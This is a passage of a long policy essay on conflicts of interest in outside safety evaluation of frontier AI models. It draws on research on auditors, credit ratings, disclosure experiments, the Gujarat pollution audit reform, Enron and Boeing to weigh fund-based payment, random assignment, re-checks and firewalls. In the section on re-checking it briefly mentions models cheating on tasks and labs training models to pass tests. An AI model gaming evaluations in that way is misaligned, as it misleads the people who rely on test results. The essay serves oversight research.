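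The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat ties to competitors more strictly. On their treatment guideline panels, a member's tie to a company counts as a conflict if that company makes a competing product. The member may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected. In its September letter, the Forum moves in the same direction by saying that frontier AI companies in general shouldn't own or govern embedded evaluators. But the letter is an appeal to the labs and doesn't amend AEF-1.

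The standard's questions about family shareholdings appear to cover only spouses, equivalent partners and dependants, so a sister's shares fall under the general duty alone. METR went further than these questions require by disclosing its staff's personal relationships with lab employees.

Donors' investments are harder to cover because an evaluator may not know about them. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could ask its largest donors to declare such stakes as a condition of accepting their money, but a small organisation may be reluctant to question the people who pay its salaries.

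After Bak-Coleman's first essay on the subject, people involved in the project contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. The Forum doesn't appear to have publicly answered his criticisms of the standard itself. Its September letter, which predates both essays, cites AEF-1 as an example of suitable terms and admits that "far more work will be necessary".

Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but the gaps he found show only that a dishonest or careless evaluator could leave things out. His best example also partly weakens his case, because the public knows about the Anthropic job talks from METR's own disclosure.

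### How sincere people become biased

A conflict of interest can lead even an honest evaluator into self-serving bias, the tendency to reach conclusions that suit one's interests while believing the evidence supports them.

Linda Babcock and colleagues showed this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the same documents from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each privately predicted what a judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

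When the students knew their roles before reading the documents, the motorcyclists' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the drivers'. When they learned their roles only after reading, the difference was about $7,000. The share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 28 percent to 6 percent. Everyone had the same facts and a reason to be accurate, so the difference seems to come largely from how people interpret evidence once they know which answer would help them.

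If bias enters while someone is reading the evidence, recusal from the final vote comes too late, because their summaries and choice of data may already have influenced everyone else. This is a good argument for the accountants' rule that a conflicted auditor stops work immediately, and it suggests that a later review like METR's is a weaker protection.

Conflicts of interest can bias professionals too. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore describe a study in which 139 auditors from large accounting firms each judged several ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30 percent more likely to accept its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor. No real client was paying them, so merely imagining whom they worked for seems to have influenced their judgment.

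None of these people were evaluating AI models, and the effect could be much larger or smaller for METR. Much of an AI evaluation is running code and counting successes, which leaves less room for wishful interpretation than a lawsuit does. But many conclusions, such as how much of a speed-up to attribute to AI, still depend heavily on judgment.

### When advisers disclose a conflict

Disclosure should help if readers become more sceptical and the conflicted person behaves as before. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to estimate how much money was in each of six jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could study the jars more closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30, so the estimators had good reason to listen to them.

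The researchers paid some advisers when the estimator guessed accurately. They paid others more when the estimator guessed high, which gave those advisers a conflict of interest. Only some estimators learned about this payment.

| How the adviser earned money | Adviser's average suggestion | Estimator's average guess |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| From high guesses, without disclosure | About $20 | About $17 |
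| From high guesses, with disclosure | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made estimators more sceptical. Their guesses were about $3 below the advice when they didn't know about the conflict and about $6 below it when they did. But advisers raised their suggestions by about $4 when the conflict was disclosed, which more than cancelled out the extra scepticism. With disclosure, estimators earned less and conflicted advisers earned more.

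Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel free to exaggerate because listeners have had fair warning, which psychologists call moral licensing. In later experiments, published in 2011, the same researchers found that people considered biased advice more acceptable when the adviser had disclosed the conflict.

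The experiment's results don't fully apply to AI testing. The advisers were students who had little reputation to lose, and they gained directly from every extra dollar in the estimator's guess. An evaluator that exaggerated after disclosing a conflict would risk its standing with donors, labs and other researchers. Moral licensing seems the more plausible danger. A team that has disclosed a job offer and arranged a review may feel it has dealt with the problem and examine its judgments less carefully.

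Later work suggests that disclosure can improve advice under different conditions. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) let the people receiving advice pay to punish advisers, and found that disclosure then reduced exaggeration. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Advisers who had to disclose were more likely to avoid the conflict.

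This second finding may be the best argument for disclosure in AI. An evaluator can't easily avoid needing access to a model, but its staff can wait until an assessment is over before discussing a job with the lab. They are more likely to wait if the published report would mention the talks. The rule can only have this effect if people know about it beforehand, which is a reason to prefer a specific question about job offers to a general duty that each evaluator interprets afterwards.

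### How readers use disclosures

Readers can't tell from even an honest disclosure how much to adjust a result. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that differed in quality and in who had paid for them. The odds that doctors would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the US government had. The doctors marked down industry-funded trials as much when the methods were strong as when they were weak.

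Other readers barely react to disclosures. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) ran a trial covering 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They randomly chose which peer reviewers would see the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures. Reviewers who saw them gave an average quality score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from those who didn't. The researchers found no effect on the ratings, even though the reviewers were experts whose job was to find faults.

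The two studies may differ because the doctors read short summaries in which the funder stood out, while the reviewers had full papers to judge. Readers of AI evaluations are in a harder position than either group when a lab has redacted the underlying evidence. Peer reviewers who distrust an author can check the methods and results more closely. Readers of METR's Anthropic assessment could examine only what METR published, which left out most of the evidence that had persuaded it.

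Disclosure still helps readers who can compare reports from evaluators with different ties. A regulator or journalist could also use it to decide which finding to check first. Both uses require a second source of evidence, which may not exist for an unreleased model.

### Conflicts that affect a whole organisation

Recusal works best when the conflict belongs to one person and somebody else can do the job. METR could find a colleague without that conflict to check the work of the team member with the job offer, but everyone on the team had a stake in METR's future access to Anthropic. METR acknowledged in the assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect that access.

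Anthropic's agreement with SecureBio clearly shows the same pressure. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of an Anthropic risk report. It currently has the lowest of three levels of access and needs approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Starting a new partnership with limited access is reasonable, and nothing suggests that Anthropic has asked for a kinder report. But SecureBio will write its review knowing that Anthropic will soon decide how much SecureBio may see and publish next time.

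Readers learn little about a particular evaluator when it discloses this pressure, because everyone who tests unreleased models faces some version of it. If readers discounted every report for that reason, they could rely only on what the labs publish about themselves.

Disclosure also can't replace evidence that a lab declines to provide. Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion on the question. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed the change, but readers still don't know what the check would have found.

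The Forum's letter asks labs to protect evaluators from retaliation, including through funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Such funding would help an evaluator survive losing a client. But a lab that disliked a report wouldn't have to retaliate openly, because it could choose a different evaluator for its next model.

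## Does it help if the tested company no longer picks and pays its tester?

An outside body could assign and pay evaluators so that AI companies can't drop the ones who criticize them. Nobody seems to have tried this with private AI evaluators. But researchers have tested it on pollution auditors in India, and others have studied how bond ratings and factory inspections vary with who pays for them.

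### The cost of an honest report

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new state laws on AI auditing, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they test, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An example with invented numbers shows how much pressure a contract could create.

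Suppose an evaluator hopes for another contract from the same lab, worth $1 million. It has a 90 percent chance of getting the contract if its current report is favourable and a 50 percent chance if the report is critical. The contract is therefore worth $900,000 on average after a favourable report and $500,000 after a critical one, so a critical report costs the evaluator an average of $400,000.

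A penalty for false reports could offset this cost if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught came to at least $400,000. That requires a penalty of at least $8 million if 5 percent of false reports are caught, or $2 million if 20 percent are. Since $8 million is more than half of METR's 2024 revenue, a small evaluator might close instead of paying. Catching more false reports is probably more practical than raising the penalty.

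If an outside body assigns every contract without regard to earlier findings, the evaluator has the same chance of getting the next $1 million whatever it reports, so reporting honestly no longer lowers its expected income.

Real evaluators also care about their reputations, and some labs may prefer a strict tester because its approval will convince more people. Evaluators would then lose less by being candid than in the example. But the example also leaves out a weakness of assignment, which is that an evaluator that earns the same whatever it finds has no financial reason to test thoroughly, even though it has none to flatter the lab.

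### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report.

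But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, inferred that auditors often skipped some of the measurements. They then worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, randomly placing 233 under a new system and leaving 240 under the old one.

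Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter received 35,000.

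Late in the second year, the colleges re-checked a sample of plants under both systems. The table compares their readings with the auditors', using figures calculated from Duflo and colleagues' regression estimates.

| | Plant picks and pays the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | About 85 percent | About 67 percent |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | About 56 percent | About 62 percent |
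| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | About 29 percent | About 5 percent |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The old reports also looked invented. For particulates, a form of air pollution, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, but only 19 percent of the re-checks did. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, while the re-checks found that 59 percent did.

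Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. Better auditors might also have joined the new system, but that can't explain the whole result.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system than under the old one. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, though the researchers had evidence that those readings were genuine. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so honest audits seem to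 have changed behaviour mainly where a plant had a serious penalty to fear.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all these changes together, so they couldn't measure the effect of separate payment alone. They doubted that some of the changes would work on their own. If a central pool had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, plants could have kept looking for a lenient one. If the researchers had assigned auditors but paid them too little to cover the cost of taking measurements, auditors might still have made up numbers.

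The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the start, before the accuracy bonuses existed. When the bonuses began, reported pollution jumped by another 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system. The researchers hadn't randomised the bonuses separately, so something else could have caused the jump, but its timing suggests that paying for accuracy helped.

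The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the extra spending on pollution control, and the researchers tentatively valued the benefits at $7,300. They warned that the results might fade over time if the re-checkers began colluding with auditors.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit ratings provide evidence about the effect of who pays, without random assignment or re-checks. In 1974, the rating agency Standard and Poor's (S&P) switched from charging the investors who used its ratings to charging the issuers whose bonds it rated, as its competitor Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the switch.

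While investors were paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers instead, the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest. The comparison with Moody's makes it unlikely that bonds had become safer. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, because the expected fee was higher or the bond was riskier.

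This comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of payment. But S&P chose when to switch, and other changes inside the agency might have affected ratings of the same bonds. A higher rating also isn't necessarily less accurate. S&P's earlier ratings could have been too harsh, since investors who want to buy a bond cheaply may welcome a low rating.

Investors can also have reasons to want a high rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. A better rating could let some investors set aside less capital to hold those bonds. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study in which participants' ratings leaned towards whatever suited their investor client. The bias was smaller when the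 rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice it.

The Progressive Policy Institute defends charging issuers for ratings. It argues that this gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that even around the 2008 crisis, mortgage securities with better ratings defaulted less often. That shows the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but every rating could still have been too high. An AI evaluator could rank five models correctly by how dangerous they are and still call all five safe. A release decision depends less on a model's rank than on whether the model is over the danger threshold.

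### Factory inspections paid for by suppliers

Many companies hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

The researchers couldn't randomly assign who paid for each audit. Well-run factories may be more willing to pay because they expect to pass, so some of the difference could reflect better conditions. Auditors also reported fewer violations when the team had visited the supplier before or had less training. An AI company that stopped paying its tester could still get a team with little training, or one that had grown comfortable with the company's staff.

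Short and Toffel reviewed studies of financial, supply-chain and government-programme auditors. They found that auditors tend to be more lenient when the audited firm pays them directly, when they can sell it other services, and when they face more competition.

The finding on competition raises a concern for AI, because almost everyone who writes about AI evaluation wants more evaluators. If labs keep choosing their testers, having more evaluators also gives labs more chances to find a lenient one. Randomly assigning testers to labs would let the field grow without creating that problem.

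### A shared fund for AI testing

In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay evaluators on behalf of AI companies. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of what it invests in data centres and other capital for general-purpose AI. They calculated that this would be $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, roughly what large listed companies pay for a financial audit. A $50 million contribution would be more than three times METR's 2024 revenue.

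An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set conditions for evaluators, such as experience in attacking models to find their weaknesses, and approve a list of testing methods. Evaluators would rotate off a company after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

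The proposal does not specify how the fund would match evaluators with labs. If the fund's managers chose case by case, evaluators might try to please them. A random draw among qualified evaluators would remove much of that incentive, and the fund could publish the results of each draw so outsiders could check them.

Even then, labs could keep out a strict evaluator by influencing the list of qualified evaluators. They could do much the same by influencing who gets a certificate from the Standards Authority that Koivula and Tlaie propose. The two also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. That would be practical, but the founders could then shape the list before anyone independent took over.

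The labs could also threaten to stop contributing. If five labs paid equal shares, losing one would cut the fund's income by a fifth. No plant in Gujarat could make this threat, because the researchers had raised the money for the pool. The experiment is good evidence for changing how auditors get their work and pay, but it didn't test a pool financed by the companies under audit. A compulsory levy would come closer to the Gujarat arrangement than voluntary contributions. Binding commitments for several years would also help.

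A fund also couldn't easily stop a lab from hiring a second evaluator and advertising the more favorable report. But it could at least publish its own evaluator's report in full, so that readers could compare the two.

### Governments, donors, customers and insurers as payers

A government could collect a levy from labs and use it to pay private evaluators. No lab could then cut off the money after a bad report. But the government might have a stake in the results, either because it wants its country's labs to stay ahead of foreign competitors or because it is a large customer of the lab being tested. Evaluators would also have to worry about the next budget unless the law protected the levy from yearly political decisions.

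Because of donations, METR and some other evaluators already don't depend on lab fees, but labs still decide which evaluators to invite back. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the number of assessments they want. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, similarly said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model".

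Business customers could pay for tests of the models they plan to use. They would want to know about faults, but each would prefer that someone else paid, because a report is easy to share. Credit rating agencies seem to have had the same problem. One common explanation for their switch from charging investors to charging issuers is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings.

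Insurers might have a stronger reason to pay for accurate tests. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that governments should require AI companies to carry liability insurance. An insurer that accepted a careless safety report could later lose its own money. Insurance works best for harms common enough to price and small enough to insure. If a model caused a catastrophe, the damage could far exceed the policy's limit, and the insurer would have no financial reason to care about the excess. Koivula and Tlaie also see promise in insurance but note that AI risks, unlike car accidents, may be global and affect many customers at once.

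Weil was responding to proposals in which labs would keep choosing their own overseers. In one version, described in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), governments would require AI companies to buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the buyers. The government would set the goals, and Hadfield and Clark argue that competition would encourage private regulators to develop better methods than a government could.

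In the illustrative example, the penalty could be the loss of a licence and, with it, every future contract, which could easily be worth more than $8 million. But Gujarat's auditors also needed a certificate, and the threat of losing it didn't stop them from reporting false numbers while plants picked and paid them. A licensing system would need frequent re-checks and a government willing to withdraw licences.

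### The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute's rules

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to work out how outside auditing of advanced AI could become effective and universal. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank. He was also the lead writer of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes rules for auditors' funding.

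Like AEF-1, the paper rules out pay that depends on the findings. It also says auditing firms should keep their audits strictly separate from consulting work. Because auditors may still hope for repeat business, it calls for standard contract terms and for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't rely on the audited company. The standard terms are meant to stop labs from looking for auditors who will accept weaker ones.

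The paper also says that no single client should provide a "material" share of an auditing firm's revenue. Other industries often set the limit at 10 or 15 percent of yearly fees. An evaluator funded entirely by equal contracts with leading labs would need at least seven labs as clients to stay under 15 percent, and there may not be seven willing to pay. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on clients outside frontier AI.

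If a shared fund paid for all the tests, an evaluator would depend on the fund for most of its income. That is safer only if the people who run the fund don't care whether a particular report is favourable.

*Frontier AI Auditing* discusses levies, insurers and pools run by regulators, but recommends none of them because it found little evidence on how well they work. It describes payment by insurers or regulators as deserving particular attention. By November 2026, labs were still making their own arrangements, as OpenAI did with its four assessors.

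AVERI itself had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. AVERI is a think tank that studies auditing, so this tie probably matters less than it would for an organisation that decides whether a model is safe. But its recommendations could affect how much its donors' employers have to pay.

### Are there enough testers to assign?

In Gujarat, 42 auditing firms took part in the first year, and more of them volunteered for the new system than the researchers needed. Any of them could measure pollution at any eligible plant. AI evaluators are harder to swap because they have different expertise. SecureBio tests knowledge of biology, while Apollo Research specialises in deception. Choosing evaluators at random from the whole field could assign a biology test to people who have never run one.

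The fund could choose a tester at random within each speciality, but some specialities may have only two or three qualified organisations. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety testing of frontier AI, including staff at government institutes. It estimated that Apollo had 15 to 20 employees. Excluding evaluators with ties to the lab would leave even fewer to choose from.

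A small pool also makes any veto more powerful. Suppose four evaluators are eligible for the $1 million contract and the lab may reject one before the draw. A lenient evaluator has a one in three chance of getting the work if the lab rejects somebody else, while a critical evaluator that the lab rejects has no chance. Candour then costs an evaluator about $333,000 in expected revenue, nearly as much as when the lab chose its own tester. With 20 eligible evaluators, it would cost only about $53,000.

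Labs may have good reasons to reject an evaluator, such as poor security or close ties to a competitor. They could give those reasons to an independent arbitrator, who would decide whether to replace the evaluator. This would be slower than letting labs veto evaluators themselves, but a lab couldn't reject one just for being critical.

Steady pay could increase the number of evaluators. Gujarat's new system paid auditors nearly twice the usual price, which probably helps explain why so many volunteered. In the meantime, a fund could assign one lead evaluator and let it hire specialists, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests for audits that need several kinds of expertise.

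Random assignment may also waste knowledge, because an evaluator can spend weeks learning how a lab trains and deploys its models, and a new one would have to start again. Duflo and colleagues expected similar problems in financial auditing, and suggested assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn about a client. A tester assigned for three years would know the lab better, but would also have more time to form friendships there. Rotation alone probably isn't enough, since Gujarat's old system already limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant.

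### Re-checking an AI test

AI evaluators have fewer agreed measurements than the Gujarat re-checkers, who could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

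Re-checks could still work for parts of a test. A second team could rerun a random sample of tasks with the same model version and settings, and compare the scores. It could also read the original records to check whether the first team had counted cheating as success. These checks would catch invented or careless results.

Paying evaluators for agreement would be riskier when the conclusion depends on judgment. An evaluator that discovered a danger would look inaccurate if the second team missed it. After losing a few bonuses this way, evaluators might give the answer they expected from others. A fund could avoid this by tying bonuses only to results that another team can reproduce, and by paying separately for new problems that the evaluator can demonstrate.

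### Who grants access to the model?

A lab that no longer picks or pays its tester may still control access. It could give an evaluator known to be strict only the minimum time, and give a friendlier one extra weeks and quick answers from engineers. Bak-Coleman objects that the AEF-1 standard can't stop labs from using future access as leverage over a current evaluation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that contracts state what the auditor may examine, and that an independent mediator quickly settle disputes about access. Auditors would run their tests in secure environments that the lab couldn't observe, so that it couldn't train a model to pass them. If the lab withheld something without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion. This last rule would discourage secrecy, though auditors would need to distinguish real trade secrets from excuses.

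Gujarat shows how hard it can be to make every company take part. The state could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity for failing to submit an audit. Even so, about 30 percent of the plants under the new system submitted none each year, a similar share to that under the old system. Some had closed or turned out not to need an audit, but others risked a penalty. A voluntary AI fund would have no comparable penalty for a lab that refused its testers access.

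## Do firewalls and independent panels work inside one organisation?

An AI company usually decides whether to release its model, even after outsiders have tested it. It can reduce the conflict of interest in that decision without founding or funding a new body, by putting a firewall around its own testers or giving the final say to an independent panel. But the company usually sets up these arrangements itself, so it may leave gaps in them or weaken them once they become inconvenient.

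### What a firewall separates

Suppose a lab's own safety team is testing a model a month before its planned launch. A complete firewall would cover the team's reporting line, pay, information, staff and power over publication.

The head of the testing team would report to a board committee, because an executive who wanted to launch on time could otherwise cut the testing short. The testers' pay and promotion wouldn't depend on the launch. That is hard to arrange at a lab, where many employees own shares that could lose value if a bad result delayed a product. Product managers wouldn't see draft findings, and the engineers training the model wouldn't see the test questions. Nobody would test a model they had helped to build. The team could publish its report, or at least send it to the board, without the product managers' permission.

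One gap in a firewall can defeat its other protections. For example, a manager who sets a tester's bonus can discourage a harsh report without ever seeing a draft. A firewall can also be too strict, because testers who never talk to the engineers may not learn how the model works and may run the wrong tests.

### Three types of inspection body

ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for organisations that inspect things such as products, factories and vehicles, sets different levels of separation that inspectors must meet. Its 2012 edition recognised three types of inspection body.

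| Type | Where the inspectors work | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | An organisation independent of everyone with an interest in the item | It doesn't design, make, supply, own, use or maintain the items it inspects |
| B | A separate unit that inspects only for its parent organisation | The unit takes no part in designing, making or maintaining the items |
| C | An organisation that may also make or service the items, and may inspect for outside customers | The same person doesn't make or service an item and then inspect it |

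A third edition replaced it on 27 March 2026, though UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* gives inspection bodies three years to switch. According to European Accreditation, the new edition has only two types, Type A and Type non-A.

NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation authority, traces the non-A conditions to the old Type C. The organisation must separate responsibility for inspection from its other activities, and the same person can't make and inspect an item unless the inspection scheme's rules allow it. An in-house unit therefore seems able to do some design work, which a Type B unit could not. Inspectors of either type must still be impartial, and their employer can't pay them in a way that influences the results.

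A lab's safety team could only be Type non-A. An outside evaluator could be Type A, but not if a rival lab controlled it, because the new edition also bars Type A bodies from links to companies that make "similar competitive items". The AEF-1 standard has no such ban. But a Type A inspector can take fees from the company whose product it inspects, so even the strictest type doesn't remove the pressure that comes from payment.

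The standard's types describe how inspectors should be organised, but not how much each degree of separation improves their judgments. Accounting, banking and aviation provide some evidence on that.

### Arthur Andersen's work for Enron

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had a group of technical experts who could give its audit teams a second opinion. One of them, Carl Bass, objected to how Enron accounted for some of its deals. The audit team overruled him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in early 2001 after Enron complained. Enron went bankrupt that December.

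Andersen had put a sceptical expert outside the audit team, but the team could ignore him and Enron could get him removed. Andersen's consulting work for Enron may not have caused this, since the $25 million audit fee alone would have given Andersen plenty of reason to keep Enron happy.

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 stopped accounting firms from selling many services to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal audits and the design of financial computer systems. Otherwise, a firm that had designed a client's system might have to criticise its own work. Auditors can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The Act also made that committee, whose members must be independent directors, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor.

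Researchers have found little consistent evidence that audits got worse when auditors also sold their clients other services. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought relatively more of these services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, a possible sign that managers had adjusted the figures. But Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew (2003) showed that such results depended heavily on how researchers measured the fees for these services and controlled for companies' performance. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found no link between these fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a financially distressed client might fail.

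William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) examined companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no consistent link between corrections and two of the services Congress had banned, systems design and internal auditing. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business from the tax work.

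These studies couldn't assign services to companies at random, and they mostly used fees that companies had already paid. Monika Causholli, Dennis Chambers and Jeff Payne (2014) looked at later fees. Before the Act, some companies that were about to buy more non-audit services seemed to have poorer audits, and this pattern disappeared after the Act. If Causholli and her colleagues are right, the hope of selling more consulting may matter more than the consulting an auditor has already sold.

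### Stock analysts and investment bankers

Many large banks employ both analysts, who tell investors which shares to buy, and investment bankers, who help companies sell new shares. A bank that recommended selling a company's shares could lose that company as a banking client. In 2002, New York's attorney general published emails in which analysts at Merrill Lynch privately disparaged shares they were recommending to the public.

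Ten banks settled with regulators in April 2003 for about $1.4 billion. The settlement required a firewall covering nearly everything in the lab example. Analysts and bankers needed separate reporting lines and offices. Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay, research budgets or choice of companies to cover. Analysts couldn't help bankers pitch for business, and many conversations between the two groups required a chaperone from the legal or compliance department. The banks also had to give their customers research from independent firms.

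*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009), by Ohad Kadan, Leonardo Madureira, Rong Wang and Tzachi Zach, compares analysts' recommendations before and after the settlement and related rules. It also compares analysts whose banks had recently helped sell a company's shares with analysts whose banks had not.

Before the reforms, the first group was more likely to issue optimistic recommendations. That difference disappeared afterwards, but the first group remained reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and moved share prices more, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and moved prices less. Overall, recommendations became less informative. Many banks had also replaced five-grade scales with three-grade ones, which may explain part of this loss.

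The firewall can't have caused the whole decline in optimism. Brad Barber and colleagues (2006) found that the share of "buy" ratings fell from 74 percent in mid-2000 to 42 percent in mid-2003, and most of that period came before the settlement. Share prices were also falling. The comparison between the two groups of analysts is better evidence, because the falling market affected both.

A similar firewall at an AI company might stop testers from calling a risky model safe but still leave them unwilling to call it unsafe. They could call the results inconclusive, recommend more research and let the launch go ahead. An outsider who checked only for false assurances would miss this.

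### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check on its behalf that designs meet its rules. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and they reported to it. Under a programme that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose the engineers, who reported to its managers. Around 1,500 Boeing employees came to do this work, while the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff.

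Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this, but found no evidence that they told the agency.

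The committee also obtained a survey Boeing conducted in 2016. Among employees in this role who responded, 39 percent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond, and the survey couldn't show how often pressure had changed a decision. Even so, a firewall is unreliable if more than a quarter of the people behind it are afraid to report a breach.

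Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve any new people Boeing selects for this work and assign them advisers from its own staff. Those selected can contact the FAA directly, and supervisors who interfere with their work can be fined.

An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determined who would be furloughed first, so the reforms had apparently done more to separate reporting lines than pay.

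The FAA has good reasons to use Boeing's engineers. They know the aircraft, and the agency would struggle to hire enough people to replace them. Commercial flying also became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees. Labs' safety teams also know their products, but no regulator approves their members or gives each of them an adviser to call.

### How data monitoring committees protect clinical trials

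A drug company running a large clinical trial has to know if the drug is killing people, but it can't safely look at the results during the trial. If it saw early signs of success or failure, it might change the trial or treat patients differently. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a small panel that usually includes doctors and a statistician.

The sponsor of a drug trial, often the drug's maker, normally appoints and pays the members of the trial's data monitoring committee. Members shouldn't work for the sponsor, treat patients in the trial or have a substantial financial interest in the result. Ideally, a statistician from outside the sponsor prepares the interim results. In closed sessions, the committee sees how patients on each treatment are doing, information that the sponsor and the trial's doctors don't have. It then advises the sponsor to continue, change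 or stop the trial, and the sponsor decides.

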